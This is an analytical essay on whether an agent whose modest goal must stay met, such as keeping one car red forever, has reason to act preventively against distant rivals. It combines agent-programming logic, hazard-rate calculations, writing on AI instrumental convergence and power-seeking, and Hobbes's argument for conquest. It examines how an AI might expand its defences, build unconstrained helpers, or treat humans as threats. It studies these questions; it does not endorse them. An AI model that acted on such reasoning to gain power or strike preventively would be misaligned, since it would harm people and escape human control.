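# Whether an agent that must keep a satisfied goal satisfied has reason to act against rivals

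## The question and the terms it needs

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that has goals and chooses its actions to serve them. People are agents, and so, on most accounts, are states and some computer programs. An agent with very large goals, such as ruling a continent, has an obvious reason to gather resources and push rivals aside. The case is less clear for an agent with a small goal. If it can finish with the goal, it has nothing further to want. But if the goal has to stay met, something may later undo it, possibly another agent.

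Suppose an agent's only goal is that a particular car be red. The example comes from Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers who expect advanced AI to end in disaster, on the page *Can the AI be satisfied* of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think even this AI could probably find uses for more energy, such as making extra sure that the car is red and building defences around it "so that nobody could ever paint it blue".

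The example also includes a rival in a distant town who wants every car everywhere to be blue. He has one small workshop and opens another each year. The question is whether the agent has reason to act against him now, while he is weak and far away, and, if so, when guarding a car turns into conquering the country. Thomas Hobbes worried about a similar problem among people in the seventeenth century, and scholars of international relations have long argued about it for states. It also matters to writers on AI, because people often offer modest goals as a reason to expect that AI systems will not seek power.

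### Goals that finish and goals that do not

A program needs a rule for when to stop, so people who build software agents have had to distinguish precisely between reaching a goal and keeping it satisfied. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, describe an achievement goal as one that an agent adopts to reach a certain state and drops once it has reached it, such as a Mars rover's goal of performing a science experiment. A maintenance goal is a goal to keep some state true. The same rover has the maintenance goal of always holding enough charge to return to its base, so it has to monitor the battery, keep the charge from falling too low, and restore it if it does. If finishing the experiment would drain the battery below that level, Harland and colleagues think it rational to suspend or abandon the experiment.

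Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, write such goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. Let φ stand for "the car is red". The achievement goal is then ◇φ, which means that φ holds at some point, and the maintenance goal is □φ, which means that φ holds at every point. They also give two variants that matter for the car:

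- φ U ψ: the car stays red until something else happens, for instance until its owner sells it. This is maintenance for a limited period.
- □(¬φ → ◇φ): whenever the car is not red, it becomes red again later. They call this a reactive maintenance goal, because the agent waits for things to go wrong and then fixes them.

People who ask for a red car rarely say whether they mean the reactive goal or the strict goal, □φ. If a vandal paints the car blue, an agent with the reactive goal can repaint it the next morning and still meet its goal. Under the strict goal, the agent has failed once the car is blue, and repainting it doesn't undo the failure. The reactive agent, unlike the strict one, can therefore wait until the car is vandalized before acting, but it must still be there and have paint when that happens.

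Goals differ in how much they can use up as well as in how long they last. A satiable goal, which some writers call a bounded goal, is one that a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy. An open-ended goal is one that more resources can always serve better. Soares and Yudkowsky's example of a satiable goal is the desire for oxygen, which is easier to satisfy than the desire for wealth. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but someone with enough air does not usually build up an ever-growing stock of canisters.

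Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, draw nearly the same distinction, with "maximize pleasure" as an open-ended goal and "have fun tonight" as a closed-ended one. They classify a goal by whether its content is limited in time and space. The goal of keeping one car red forever is very limited in space but not in time. It seems satiable, since paint, a garage and an occasional inspection look like enough to achieve it. Much of the dispute is about whether it remains satiable once the agent must guard the car against everything that could ever happen to it.

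The example also deliberately leaves out any open-ended goal. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that a set of satiable goals becomes open-ended as a whole if it includes even one open-ended goal. That seems right, but an agent that wants a red car and endless wealth expands because of the wealth. Giving the agent only the car isolates the harder case, in which no part of the agent wants more for its own sake.

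### Satisfied agents, expansionists and the security motive

A satisfied agent's goals are currently met, and it would gain only safety from more territory or resources. The agent with the red car is satisfied once the car is painted. An expansionist, such as the man with the blue workshops, seeks ever more territory or resources because its goals are open-ended. Both terms describe what an agent wants, which may not match how it acts. A satisfied agent might seize the next street to protect its garage, and an expansionist might stay put for years because it is too weak to expand.

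The closest pair of terms in recent writing on AI is "restrained" and "aggressive", from *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their distinction depends on what a state would do to its rivals if it had overwhelming power, regardless of its motive. A state that crushed its rivals purely out of fear would therefore count as aggressive, but it could still be a satisfied agent in the sense used here.

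This kind of fear is the security motive, a reason to act against another agent only because that agent might later undo what one has. A motive passes the test if it would disappear along with the danger. If the owner of the red car knew for certain that the blue painter would never come near it, the owner would have no reason to act against him.

Other motives can lead to the same harm and are easily confused with the security motive. Soares and Yudkowsky list several reasons why even an AI that can be fully satisfied might be bad for people. It might see people as competitors for the same solar system, or as a source of threats, especially since they could build a rival superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). It might also ruin the Earth incidentally while digging up materials. Only the worry about threats is a security motive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same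 distinction in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". An argument about resources does not apply to an agent that already has all the paint it needs.

Bostrom also describes goal-content integrity, which means keeping a goal unchanged and is different from keeping it satisfied. An agent that expects to work for its present goals in the future has reason to stop anyone from altering them. In the car example, this gives the agent reason to stop someone from reprogramming it to prefer blue, but its goal could stay the same and still go unsatisfied if someone painted the car.

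### Preemptive and preventive action

Military writers distinguish preemptive from preventive action. Preemptive action is a strike against an enemy that has already decided to fight, made when its attack is under way or believed to be imminent. Preventive action is a strike against a rival that may become dangerous later. Tackling the blue painter as he walks up the drive with an open tin would be preemptive, while burning down his workshop in the next town because he may own many more in ten years would be preventive.

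The two require different knowledge. The agent on the drive has to be right about what the painter is doing at that moment, while the arsonist has to be right about what the painter will be able to do years from now and whether he will ever take an interest in this car. Questions about distant, expanding rivals are nearly always questions about prevention.

Writers on AI do not distinguish consistently between "preemptive" and "preventive". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to build superintelligence would be self-defeating, uses "preemptive" for strikes that states might make on a rival's unfinished project, when the rival need not be about to attack anyone. In military usage, such strikes are preventive. Patell and Guest call the same scenario preventive conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also uses "preventive", observing that states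 which feared a rival's decisive gain in power have turned to preventive war in the past, though it gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI.

### Why modest goals look safe

Much of the worry about power-seeking AI rests on an idea called instrumental convergence. Things like staying in operation and having resources help with almost any final goal, so Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. For example, staying switched on helps both a machine built to fetch coffee and one built to make paperclips.

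How much follows from this is contested. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would be useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and the much stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the leading arguments do not establish the third. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea of instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because we often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. He expects it to predict more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

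The worry seems weakest for satiable goals. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has objected that extreme amounts of power do not in general serve a goal better than moderate amounts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer in part that developers have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals, and that extreme amounts of power would help with many of those. That answer does not apply to the agent with the red car. But they also say that even slightly reducing the chance of being destroyed or altered is useful for a great many goals, and an agent with a modest goal may well care about that.

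Several people have found modest goals reassuring or tried to design AI systems around them. The forum discussion *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* opens with the argument that an agent has no incentive to keep pursuing a subgoal once it has accomplished the goal behind it, and that current models "satisfice", or settle for good enough. One reply was that a goal such as being helpful has no natural stopping point, and the questioner answered that models trained to be helpful stop without trouble. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based designs* describes work on agents that meet set constraints without maximizing anything. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers giving AI systems the things they want that cost little, so that they need not do anything subversive to get them. A main drawback it names is that an AI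 that wants to disempower its developers anyway may be better placed to do so once its small wants are satisfied.

In an essay on what it takes for an AI to seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a framework that helps explain why a satisfied goal can seem reassuring. He compares the AI's best option that involves "going rogue" with its best option that does not. The comparison depends on how satisfied the AI is with the second option, how much it wants the power it could gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power, and how much it fears failing. The AI also needs to care about a future long enough for the power to be useful. An AI with a coding task due in ten minutes, for example, has no time to steal computers and put them to work.

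A modest agent is content with the quiet option and has little use for power, so the comparison seems to favour leaving things alone. A maintenance goal weakens that case in two ways. It can extend the period the agent cares about, perhaps indefinitely. It also makes the value of the quiet option depend on how long the quiet will last. If the owner of the red car expects someone to paint it blue in fifty years, doing nothing is worth less than it looks today.

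*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page by Soares and Yudkowsky, argues separately that training is unlikely to produce a very capable AI that stays easily satisfied. The argument from maintenance goals would matter even if they were wrong about that, because it starts from the assumption that the agent wants one red car and nothing else.

### The argument in four steps

Soares and Yudkowsky argue in a single sentence that an AI wishing to defend just one thing until the end of time would want the universe's resources spent on defences, even against distant aliens who might arrive millions of years from now. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. The reasoning is easier to examine step by step.

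1. Something can undo a goal after the agent has met it.
2. Other agents are among the things that could undo it.
3. Acting early against those agents is the best protection.
4. Nothing stops such protection from growing without limit.

Any of these can fail. If the agent wanted the car to be red only on the day of a wedding, nothing that happens after that day can undo the satisfied goal. If nobody else can reach the car, or nobody cares what colour it is, only rust and sunlight threaten the paint. A good lock may protect the car better than a raid on the painter's workshop, particularly if the raid gives the painter's friends a reason to come looking for the car. And at some point the drawbacks of building another wall may outweigh the safety it adds.

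What the agent has reason to do depends on how much of the argument succeeds. An agent that accepts only that the paint might not last will buy varnish. One that also worries about other people will lock the garage and watch the road. Striking early and growing without limit are separate conclusions. The agent could burn down one workshop and leave everyone alone afterwards, or it could attack nobody but keep adding walls around the garage until the neighbours had no room left.

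## Why a goal that must stay met leaves a reason to act

The first step of the argument is that something can undo a goal after the agent has met it. This is true of maintenance goals but not of achievement goals.

### What a record of the past can settle

Temporal logic gives a precise way to distinguish a goal that must be met once from one that must stay met. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, ask what an observer can conclude about an endless process after watching only its beginning. They call the record so far definitive if no continuation could change the answer. For "eventually red" (◇φ), the record becomes definitive the first time the car is red. For "always red" (□φ), it becomes definitive only if the car stops being red, and then the answer is no. Any other record gets a question mark instead of true or false, so "always red" still gets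 a question mark after the car has been red for ten thousand years.

A goal gives an agent reason to act only while its actions can still make a difference to the answer. Under ◇φ, success ends the reason. Under □φ, only failure does, so an agent that has succeeded so far always has something left to lose. (Oddly, once someone has painted the car blue, an agent with the strict goal has no more reason to look after it than a stranger has.)

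The reactive goal requires the car to become red again after every lapse, which amounts to requiring that it be red infinitely often. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives "infinitely often" as an example of a property that no finite record can confirm or refute, so this goal differs from both of the others. An agent with this goal never finishes, but no single lapse makes the goal fail.

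### Repair and prevention

Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith (2015), writing about programmed agents in *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals*, point out that a maintenance goal, one that must stay met, is never complete in the way an achievement goal can be. They offer two substitutes. The goal is "recovery complete" when the agent has put right the latest lapse, and "permanently complete" when the goal no longer matters, for instance because the rover's mission is over. Repainting the car makes the goal recovery complete, but only something like selling the car makes it permanently complete.

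*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) builds on earlier work by Simon Duff and others to describe how BDI agents, which are programs organized around beliefs, desires and intentions, can keep a condition true. The programmer specifies the condition, a recovery goal and a preventative goal. In the paper's example, a Mars rover must keep its battery at 10% or more. A reactive rover waits until it believes the charge has fallen below 10%, then adopts the recovery goal of charging to 30%. A proactive rover adopts the preventative goal of charging to 60% as soon as it predicts that the charge will fall too low. The goal of keeping the battery at 10% or more has no success condition, so it remains in place for as long as the rover operates.

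In this design, the recovery and preventative goals are both achievement goals, which the agent can finish. The maintenance goal itself only requires monitoring, and it occasionally gives rise to one of these achievement goals. This answers the argument that an agent has no incentive to keep pursuing a subgoal once it has accomplished the goal behind it. The agent stops after each recharge, but it never accomplishes the maintenance goal behind the recharging.

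Harland and colleagues leave open how far ahead the agent should look, and whether it has reason to act against distant rivals depends almost entirely on that. An agent that looks one day ahead shuts the garage when hail is forecast. If it looks fifty years ahead, it may predict that a small workshop in another town will cause the goal to lapse.

Some evidence suggests that preventing a lapse can take fewer resources than repairing one. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, simulated a rover visiting random locations on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with a battery that lasted 40 moves and a charging depot in the middle. The reactive versions treated a charge of 20 or less as a lapse. The proactive versions only made sure that the rover could always get back to the depot. All versions reached every location, but the proactive ones used less power. This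 advantage depends on predicting lapses, which the rover could do well because only its own driving drained the battery. Where an agent can't predict lapses reliably, Wu and colleagues have it work reactively with a wider safety margin. The owner of the car, for example, might treat an unlocked garage door as the lapse instead of waiting for blue paint.

Their scheduler also does nothing when the agent has no other goals and no condition has failed, on the grounds that waiting is then the best way to keep things as they are. This is reasonable for a modest agent in a world where only its own actions change anything, such as the simulation, where a parked rover keeps its charge forever. Outside the simulation, a parked car rusts and passers-by can interfere with it, so waiting may not keep things as they are.

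### Putting a number on the danger

How strong is the reason to protect? The hazard rate gives a way to estimate it. Write h(t) for the chance per year that something undoes the goal at time t, given that nothing has done so before. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the standard formula for the chance that the goal survives to time T:

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

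If the hazard h is constant, the probability that the car keeps its colour for T years is exp(−hT). Suppose h is 0.001 a year, or about one chance in a thousand of losing the colour in any given year. The car then has a 90% chance of keeping its colour for a century and a 37% chance of keeping it for a thousand years.

If the hazard is constant, a car that has been red for a hundred years is exactly as likely to lose its colour next year as one painted this morning. Past success therefore doesn't reduce the danger, and the agent always has as much future left to protect as it had on the first day.

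To say what that future is worth, suppose each year of redness counts for 1, the agent discounts later years at a rate d, and a lost colour never comes back. The value of the goal is then

V = ∫₀^∞ exp(−dt) exp(−ht) dt = 1/(d + h)

With d = 0.05, a discount rate that an investor might use, the goal is worth 1/0.051, or about 19.6. Removing the hazard raises this to 20, a gain of 2%. With d = 0.0001, the goal is worth about 909 with the hazard and 10,000 without it, so removing the hazard multiplies its value by eleven. In general, removing a hazard h increases the goal's value by the fraction h/d. A patient agent therefore has much more to gain from making the world safer than an impatient one, even if they agree about how dangerous it is.

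The formula depends only on the sum of the hazard and the discount rate, a fact that both economists and computer scientists use. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people who care only about their own consumption and are not otherwise impatient still discount the future at a rate equal to their individual risk of death plus the risk of human extinction. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that the discount factor γ, which designers give to many learning agents, is equivalent to a known, constant hazard h, where γ = exp(−h). For instance, a factor of 0.99 per step corresponds to about a 1% chance per step that everything ends.

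But the agent wants to reduce only one of the two rates, the hazard, if it can. An agent that cares less about next year than about this year has no wish to change that.

A danger that the agent can't remove, however, has the same effect as impatience. Suppose rust and fire carry a combined hazard of 0.01 a year, which the agent can't reduce, and the blue painter adds 0.001. The car will probably not last long enough for the painter to matter much, so even for the very patient agent, getting rid of the painter adds only about 10% to the value, whereas before it multiplied the value by eleven.

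The philosopher David Thorstad makes the same point about humanity in *High risk, low reward*, arguing that pessimism about extinction makes reducing the risk less valuable. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, his simple starting model discounts each century by the chance that extinction has already happened, and the case for cutting risk is stronger when risk is lower. For the patient agent with the car, lowering the hazard from 0.002 to 0.001 adds about 433 to the value of the goal, and lowering it from 0.001 to zero adds about 9,091.

 

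An agent that has already dealt with rust, fire and theft has much more reason to worry about a painter in another town, because most of the remaining risk to the car's very long future now comes from him.

### Whether a goal can last for ever

Under any constant hazard, however small, the chance that the car stays red for ever is zero, because the survival probability exp(−hT) shrinks towards zero as T grows. The chance is above zero only if the total hazard over the whole future is finite. Statisticians who study lifetimes call the corresponding quantity, the share of subjects for whom the event never comes, the "cure fraction" (*Is there a cap on longevity?*, 2021).

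The yearly risks add up to a finite total only if they keep falling fast enough. *Survival Strategies* (2008) gives an example in which each year's risk is roughly 60% of the risk the year before. Surviving for ever is then as likely as surviving two and a half years at the first year's risk. An agent that starts with one chance in a thousand of losing would have about a 99.75% chance of surviving for ever. But according to the same essay, a single constant risk, such as a giant comet, ruins this scheme. The agent would have to get rid of every danger that does not keep shrinking.

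Even a hazard that falls towards zero can leave the car no chance of lasting for ever, if it falls too slowly. Suppose the hazard is 0.001/(t + 1) per year, where t is the number of years since the painting. The total hazard then grows without limit, yet the car has a 98.6% chance of lasting a million years. An agent that values each extra year would rate this prospect highly, and only an agent that cares about "for ever" as such would consider it hopeless.

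### Forms of goal that change the motive

Small changes in what the agent wants greatly change how much it gains from safety. The table shows how much removing a hazard of 0.001 a year would add under several versions of the goal, assuming nothing else threatens the car. Values are in years of redness, after any discounting, except where they are probabilities.

| What the agent wants | With the hazard | Without it | Gain |
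|---|---|---|---|
| Every red year counts, discount rate 0.0001 | 909 | 10,000 | elevenfold |
| Every red year counts, discount rate 0.05 | 19.6 | 20 | 2% |
| Each of the next 50 years counts equally, later years not at all | 48.8 | 50 | 2.5% |
| Discount rate 0.0001, but the agent repaints the car about a month after each lapse | 9,999 | 10,000 | under 0.01% |
| No lapse at all for 50 years | 95.1% | 100% | about 5% |
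| No lapse at all, for ever | 0 | 100% | from nothing to everything |
| At least 99% sure that the car will stay red for the coming year | satisfied (99.9%) | satisfied | none |

An end date limits an agent's motive to act against rivals, because nothing that happens after that date affects the goal. If the owner needs the car to stay red for five years, the agent can ignore a painter who will need ten years to reach it. Programmers routinely use such dates. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) describes an assistant that books a meeting and then keeps it in everyone's diary until the meeting takes place.

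A goal that lasts until an event has a less reliable end than one that lasts until a date. Amjad and colleagues note that "until" in the usual logic requires the event to happen eventually, so the goal of keeping a car "red until sold" also requires a sale. An agent that took this literally could fully achieve the goal by selling the car this afternoon. The event can also move further away. Thangarajah and colleagues describe a rover that has to keep its battery charged until it has explored a rock and a canyon. When it finds four new targets in the canyon, its estimate of how close the goal is to ending drops from 50% to 20%.

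Being able to repair lapses greatly weakens the agent's motive to remove the hazard. If the agent makes r repairs per year of lapsed time, the gain from removing the hazard falls from h/d to h/(d + r), which is almost nothing when repairs take about a month. The agent still has reason to protect itself and its supply of paint, since repairs depend on both, but it has little reason to act against a vandal with a spray can.

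Baral, Eiter and colleagues loosen the goal further in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*. They think "always" is too strong a reading of "maintain", because maintaining something implies that it goes wrong from time to time. Even "always red again eventually" can be too strong. A diligent clerk may never empty an inbox that fills faster than anyone can answer it, but it would be unfair to say the clerk wasn't maintaining it. They therefore require only that the agent be able to restore the condition within k steps if nothing interferes during those steps. An agent with this goal can be succeeding even while vandals keep repainting the car, so it has no reason to act against them unless they threaten its ability to repair. The drawback is that the car may stay blue for years while the agent still meets its goal.

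Discounting mostly affects when the agent acts. Suppose it expects an attack in a hundred years. At a discount rate of 0.05, the loss counts today for less than 1% of an immediate one, so hardly any precaution is worth taking. In year 95 the same loss counts for 78%, and the agent acts. Bostrom similarly argues that discounting need not stop expansion, because it reduces the present value of both the resources obtained far in the future and whatever the agent gives up to obtain them. He allows, though, that a very high discount rate strongly discourages investment. Discounting therefore removes the motive to act mainly where protection has to start long before the danger arrives.

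An agent with a goal of **all-or-nothing permanence** wants no lapse ever and gives no credit for a long run that ends. If some constant hazard is beyond its control, no precaution helps, because its chance of success is zero whatever it does. But if it thinks there is even one chance in a million that the total hazard over all time can be made finite, it has reason to devote all its resources to that chance, since it has no other way to succeed. A lapse in ten million years would be as bad for it as a lapse tomorrow. Soares and Yudkowsky's agent that defends one thing until the end of time seems to be either this kind or an extremely patient version of the agent that counts years.

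### Doubt about the past and danger in the future

Bostrom gives an example that resembles the red car but concerns an agent's uncertainty about whether it has met its goal. The agent's goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that they all meet the specification, and it could keep checking without end. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 12* summarizes a later version from his book *Superintelligence*, in which the goal is ten paperclips and the agent always does better by becoming more certain than by stopping.

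"Make 32 paperclips" is an achievement goal. Once the agent has made them, nothing can change the fact that it did, so it can only be unsure whether it has succeeded. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the agent miscounted, and each check would catch nine mistakes in ten. After one check the remaining doubt is about one in ten thousand, and after two it is about one in a hundred thousand. However many checks the agent makes, they can raise its chance of success by at most one in a thousand in total. A hazard of 0.001 a year, by contrast, adds a new risk of one in a thousand every year.

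People tend to forget that in Bostrom's example the agent goes on checking only if checking has no relevant downside and no alternative action has a higher expected utility. Since the benefit of each check falls steeply, even a slight preference for saving electricity should be enough to stop it. The same slight preference would not stop the agent from maintaining the car, because the benefit of maintenance doesn't shrink from year to year unless the agent has made the car safer.

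Doubt about whether the goal has been met also gives the agent less reason to worry about other people. The agent could respond by getting a better camera or counting again, and rivals would matter only if they might tamper with the camera. The goal's wording can hide whether the agent only has to confirm success or also has to maintain it. "Make 32 paperclips" is complete once the agent has made them, but "See to it that there are 32 paperclips" is a maintenance goal, so a thief could cause the agent to fail later.

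### Thresholds and lazy agents

An agent that needs only 99% certainty will stop counting its paperclips after a check or two, but for a maintenance goal the threshold must also specify a period. A hazard of 0.001 a year satisfies a 99% threshold for ten years. For a century, the hazard has to be ten times lower. A 99% threshold for all time is more demanding than it sounds, because the total hazard over the whole future must not exceed about 0.01, which no constant hazard above zero can satisfy.

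The last row of the table has a less demanding version, in which the agent must be 99% sure only about the coming year. It has no reason to act until the danger for that year rises above 1%, so it responds late and usually to something nearby. But it tolerates gradual loss. If the risk stayed at 1% every year, the car would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century.

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that people can rely on agents that settle for enough. On the *If Anyone Builds It* page about laziness, they repeat that one unsatisfied preference leaves an agent unsatisfied. They describe asking people who say they have no vast ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a reliable genie offered to do it. They add that the same effort achieves more as an agent becomes more capable. This is a good warning about real minds, which have many preferences, but the agent with the red car has only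 one.

Their other main objection is that a lazy agent might delegate. A lazy person who saw an easy way to create a hard-working servant might well do so and then leave the work to the servant. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a shorter page on the same site, puts this technically as "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium" and explains that such an AI would have no objection to building a more energetic one, or to curing its own laziness, if that took little effort.

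The force of this objection depends on the job. To get one car painted once, painting it is surely easier than building a superintelligent painter, and an agent that has finished has no work to hand over. But guarding the car for centuries is work that never ends, and a lazy agent would like to hand it to a tireless guard. The objection is therefore strongest against the goals at issue here. The best reply is probably that the guard is a new hazard. A guard cleverer than its maker might decide to paint the car another colour, so a cautious lazy agent would prefer a lock and an alarm. That gives it a reason to build a limited helper, but doesn't guarantee that it would.

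Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that training could make a very capable AI stay lazy, and not just give it a "surface patch", because they think that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing a little and then stopping. Commenters on *Superintelligence 12* disagree about this. Some cite the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people usually satisfice, meaning they pick an option that is good enough and move on, and they expect well-designed machines to do the same. Another answers that human minds are messy products of natural selection, and that a mind written from scratch could work well with a single thing to maximize. Simon's observation shows that satisficing minds can be competent, but it is little evidence about whether they would keep satisficing once they could redesign themselves.

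The post also suggests goals that would make large investments less attractive, such as risk-averse preferences, short horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. Commenters suggest limiting the computing steps, energy and space an AI may use to make its ten paperclips. One proposes telling it to make them without disturbing the world, and argues that an AI unable to understand that restriction could not understand the request for paperclips either. The commenter may be right about understanding, but Bostrom worries about an AI that understands what people meant and has a different goal.

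The energy limit comes closest to answering the objection about helpers. Limiting only the agent's own energy use would be useless if the agent could build a guard with no limit, so the commenter who proposes the limit wants the count to "somehow" include "all activity under its control". The "somehow" is fair, because a guard that works for centuries without instructions may no longer be under anyone's control.

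## Why other agents count as a special danger

Suppose hail has a one in a thousand chance of ruining the car's paint this year, and the blue painter has the same chance of reaching the car. For this year alone, the agent gains equally from removing either danger. Over fifty years, the painter is the greater danger because it may gain more workshops and learn where the car is kept, while hail will stay much the same.

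### What a rival can do that rust cannot

A rival can grow. Suppose each workshop has one chance in ten thousand per year of getting paint onto the car, and the painter opens one workshop a year. The hazard rate after t years is 0.0001 × t, and the car has a 61% chance of staying red for 100 years and a 14% chance of staying red for 200. If the painter had kept to a single workshop, the chances would be 99% and 98%.

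A rival can also adapt. Varnish that keeps out this year's rain will keep out next year's, but a painter who fails to open a lock can come back with a bolt cutter. An agent that wants to stay equally safe from him may have to keep improving its defences even if he never becomes more powerful.

Copies are a good defence against accidents, but a rival can defeat them. If the goal were only that at least one car of a certain model be red, the agent could keep several in different towns. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) calculate how much this helps in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*. Let µ be the chance of losing one copy in a year. If the copies fail independently and the agent quickly replaces any it loses, the chance of losing all N in the same year is µ^N. If µ is 0.001, three cars reduce that chance to one in a billion. No fixed number of copies gives any chance of lasting for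 ever, but a number that grows with the logarithm of time can. The agent could start with a few cars and add one each time the collection's age multiplies by ten, which means nine extra cars in the first billion years.

Extra copies protect the goal only while no single event can destroy them all, and Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared risks to dominate in practice. In their simplest example, a fraction r of M copies survive or are destroyed together and the rest are independent. If µ is the chance of losing any one copy, the chance of losing them all is µ^(1+(1−r)M). Ten cars, five of them in one garage, are therefore as safe as six independent cars, and if one event would destroy all ten, they are no safer than one car. For fires and floods, r depends on where the agent parks the cars. A rival can raise r on purpose by finding every garage and destroying all the cars on the same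 night. Sandberg and Armstrong also mention that a large collection of backups might tempt terrorists, in which case adding copies would increase the danger.

Finally, a rival can take something and stop the agent from getting it back. Vandalism hardly matters to a patient agent if it can soon repaint the car. But if the vandal drives the car away and guards it, the agent can't repaint it, and the loss is permanent.

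Agents are less dangerous than rust in one respect because they respond to incentives. For example, a fine, a payment or a promise may keep the painter away.

### Hobbes's argument for conquest by the modest

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes something very like a maintenance goal. He thinks people want not just to enjoy a thing once, but "to assure for ever the way of [their] future desire". He therefore attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". Some people could be content with moderate power, he explains, but they seek more because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have, not out of greed. He also believed that nobody's desires end before death, so his people are not quite satisfied agents, but this explanation would apply to someone who wanted nothing new.

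Chapter 13 adds the other people. Its argument has five parts:

1. People are roughly equal in strength. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others.
2. Two people sometimes want a thing that only one can have. Someone who plants, builds or owns "a convenient seat" can therefore expect others to come in force and take it.
3. No common power keeps everyone in awe, so people have to rely on their own strength.
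4. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires.
5. Others would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they could not survive for long if they only defended themselves.

Hobbes infers from the first three that the most reasonable way to be safe is "anticipation", which means mastering as many people as one can, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to be a danger. The last two extend this to people with modest aims, who must also increase their power by invasion. Hobbes calls this security motive "diffidence", meaning distrust, and separates it from competition, which makes people invade for gain, and glory, which makes them invade for reputation.

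The fifth part has by far the least support. Hobbes doesn't say why standing on the defence must eventually fail. Presumably he thinks each conquest makes the conqueror stronger while the defender stays the same size. That is plausible if conquered people and land add more strength than it takes to hold them, and if walls don't give the defender too great an advantage. Hobbes's own evidence for distrust in ordinary life counts against the claim that defence must fail, because it consists entirely of defensive measures. A man arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night, and locks his chests even in his own house.

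### Which premises do the work

Rough equality matters because it means nobody can ever feel safe. David Singh Grewal argues in *The domestic analogy revisited* that Hobbesian states can be less warlike than Hobbesian individuals because they are less vulnerable. They need spies and defences more than preemptive strikes. Hobbes says that kings stand in "the posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers, but that this posture protects their subjects' industry and so does not produce the misery individuals would suffer.

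The blue painter is weaker than the agent today, but the argument requires only that he or someone else will eventually be strong enough to get past the defences. This assumes less than equality does, and it is hard to rule out over a long enough period.

Hobbes's argument also depends on the lack of a common power, and his remedy is for everyone to submit to a sovereign with absolute authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* recounts John Locke's objection that the state of nature was preferable to living under such a sovereign's arbitrary power. The owner of the red car has a similar reason to hesitate, because a sovereign strong enough to restrain every painter could also repaint the car, and so may be a greater danger than the painters.

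Scholars disagree most about the conquerors. *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn 2021) reviews attempts to state Hobbes's argument as a game. John Rawls and David Gauthier read it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. That can't be right for modest people, who prefer mutual peace to a successful attack. Michael Moehler reads it as an assurance game, in which both sides want peace but neither is sure of the other. This fits modest people better, but it makes peace one of the stable outcomes, so Hobbes has not shown that war must follow.

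Later models mix the two kinds of people. In Hun Chung's, which has only modest people and "dominators", war is certain if there are enough dominators or if everyone values survival without limit. Schaefer and Sohn object that real people don't value their lives without limit. An agent whose only goal is that a car be red forever comes close to doing so, since it has nothing else to weigh against the loss. But attacking is the safer choice in the model, whereas attacking the painter might draw attention to the car.

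Vanderschraaf (2006), in *War or peace?*, simulated people who start with varied preferences and adjust their behaviour as they learn from repeated encounters. A small percentage of dominators was liable to drive everyone to war, because the others gradually learned to imitate them. But Schaefer and Sohn point out that this model produces no war without dominators.

Schaefer and Sohn think Hobbes needs even less than that. In their model, two strangers each choose to cooperate or attack. They get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both attack, while a lone attacker gets $3 and the victim gets nothing. A modest person's satisfaction is the money received minus α times the gap between the two players, where a higher α means a stronger dislike of inequality. Comparing the two choices shows that such a person cooperates only if the chance that the other will cooperate is at least

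1/2 + 1/(6α)

Someone with α = 1 refrains from attacking only if the chance is at least two in three. Anyone with α below 1/3 always attacks, because the required chance would be above 100%.

If α is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, universal cooperation is possible. But if a few people with α just below 1/3 join the group, they attack, so people who needed near-certainty that others would cooperate attack too. That makes cooperation from others less likely, so slightly more modest people also attack, and so on until nobody cooperates. The few who start this don't have to enjoy conquest, only to take more when they benefit from it.

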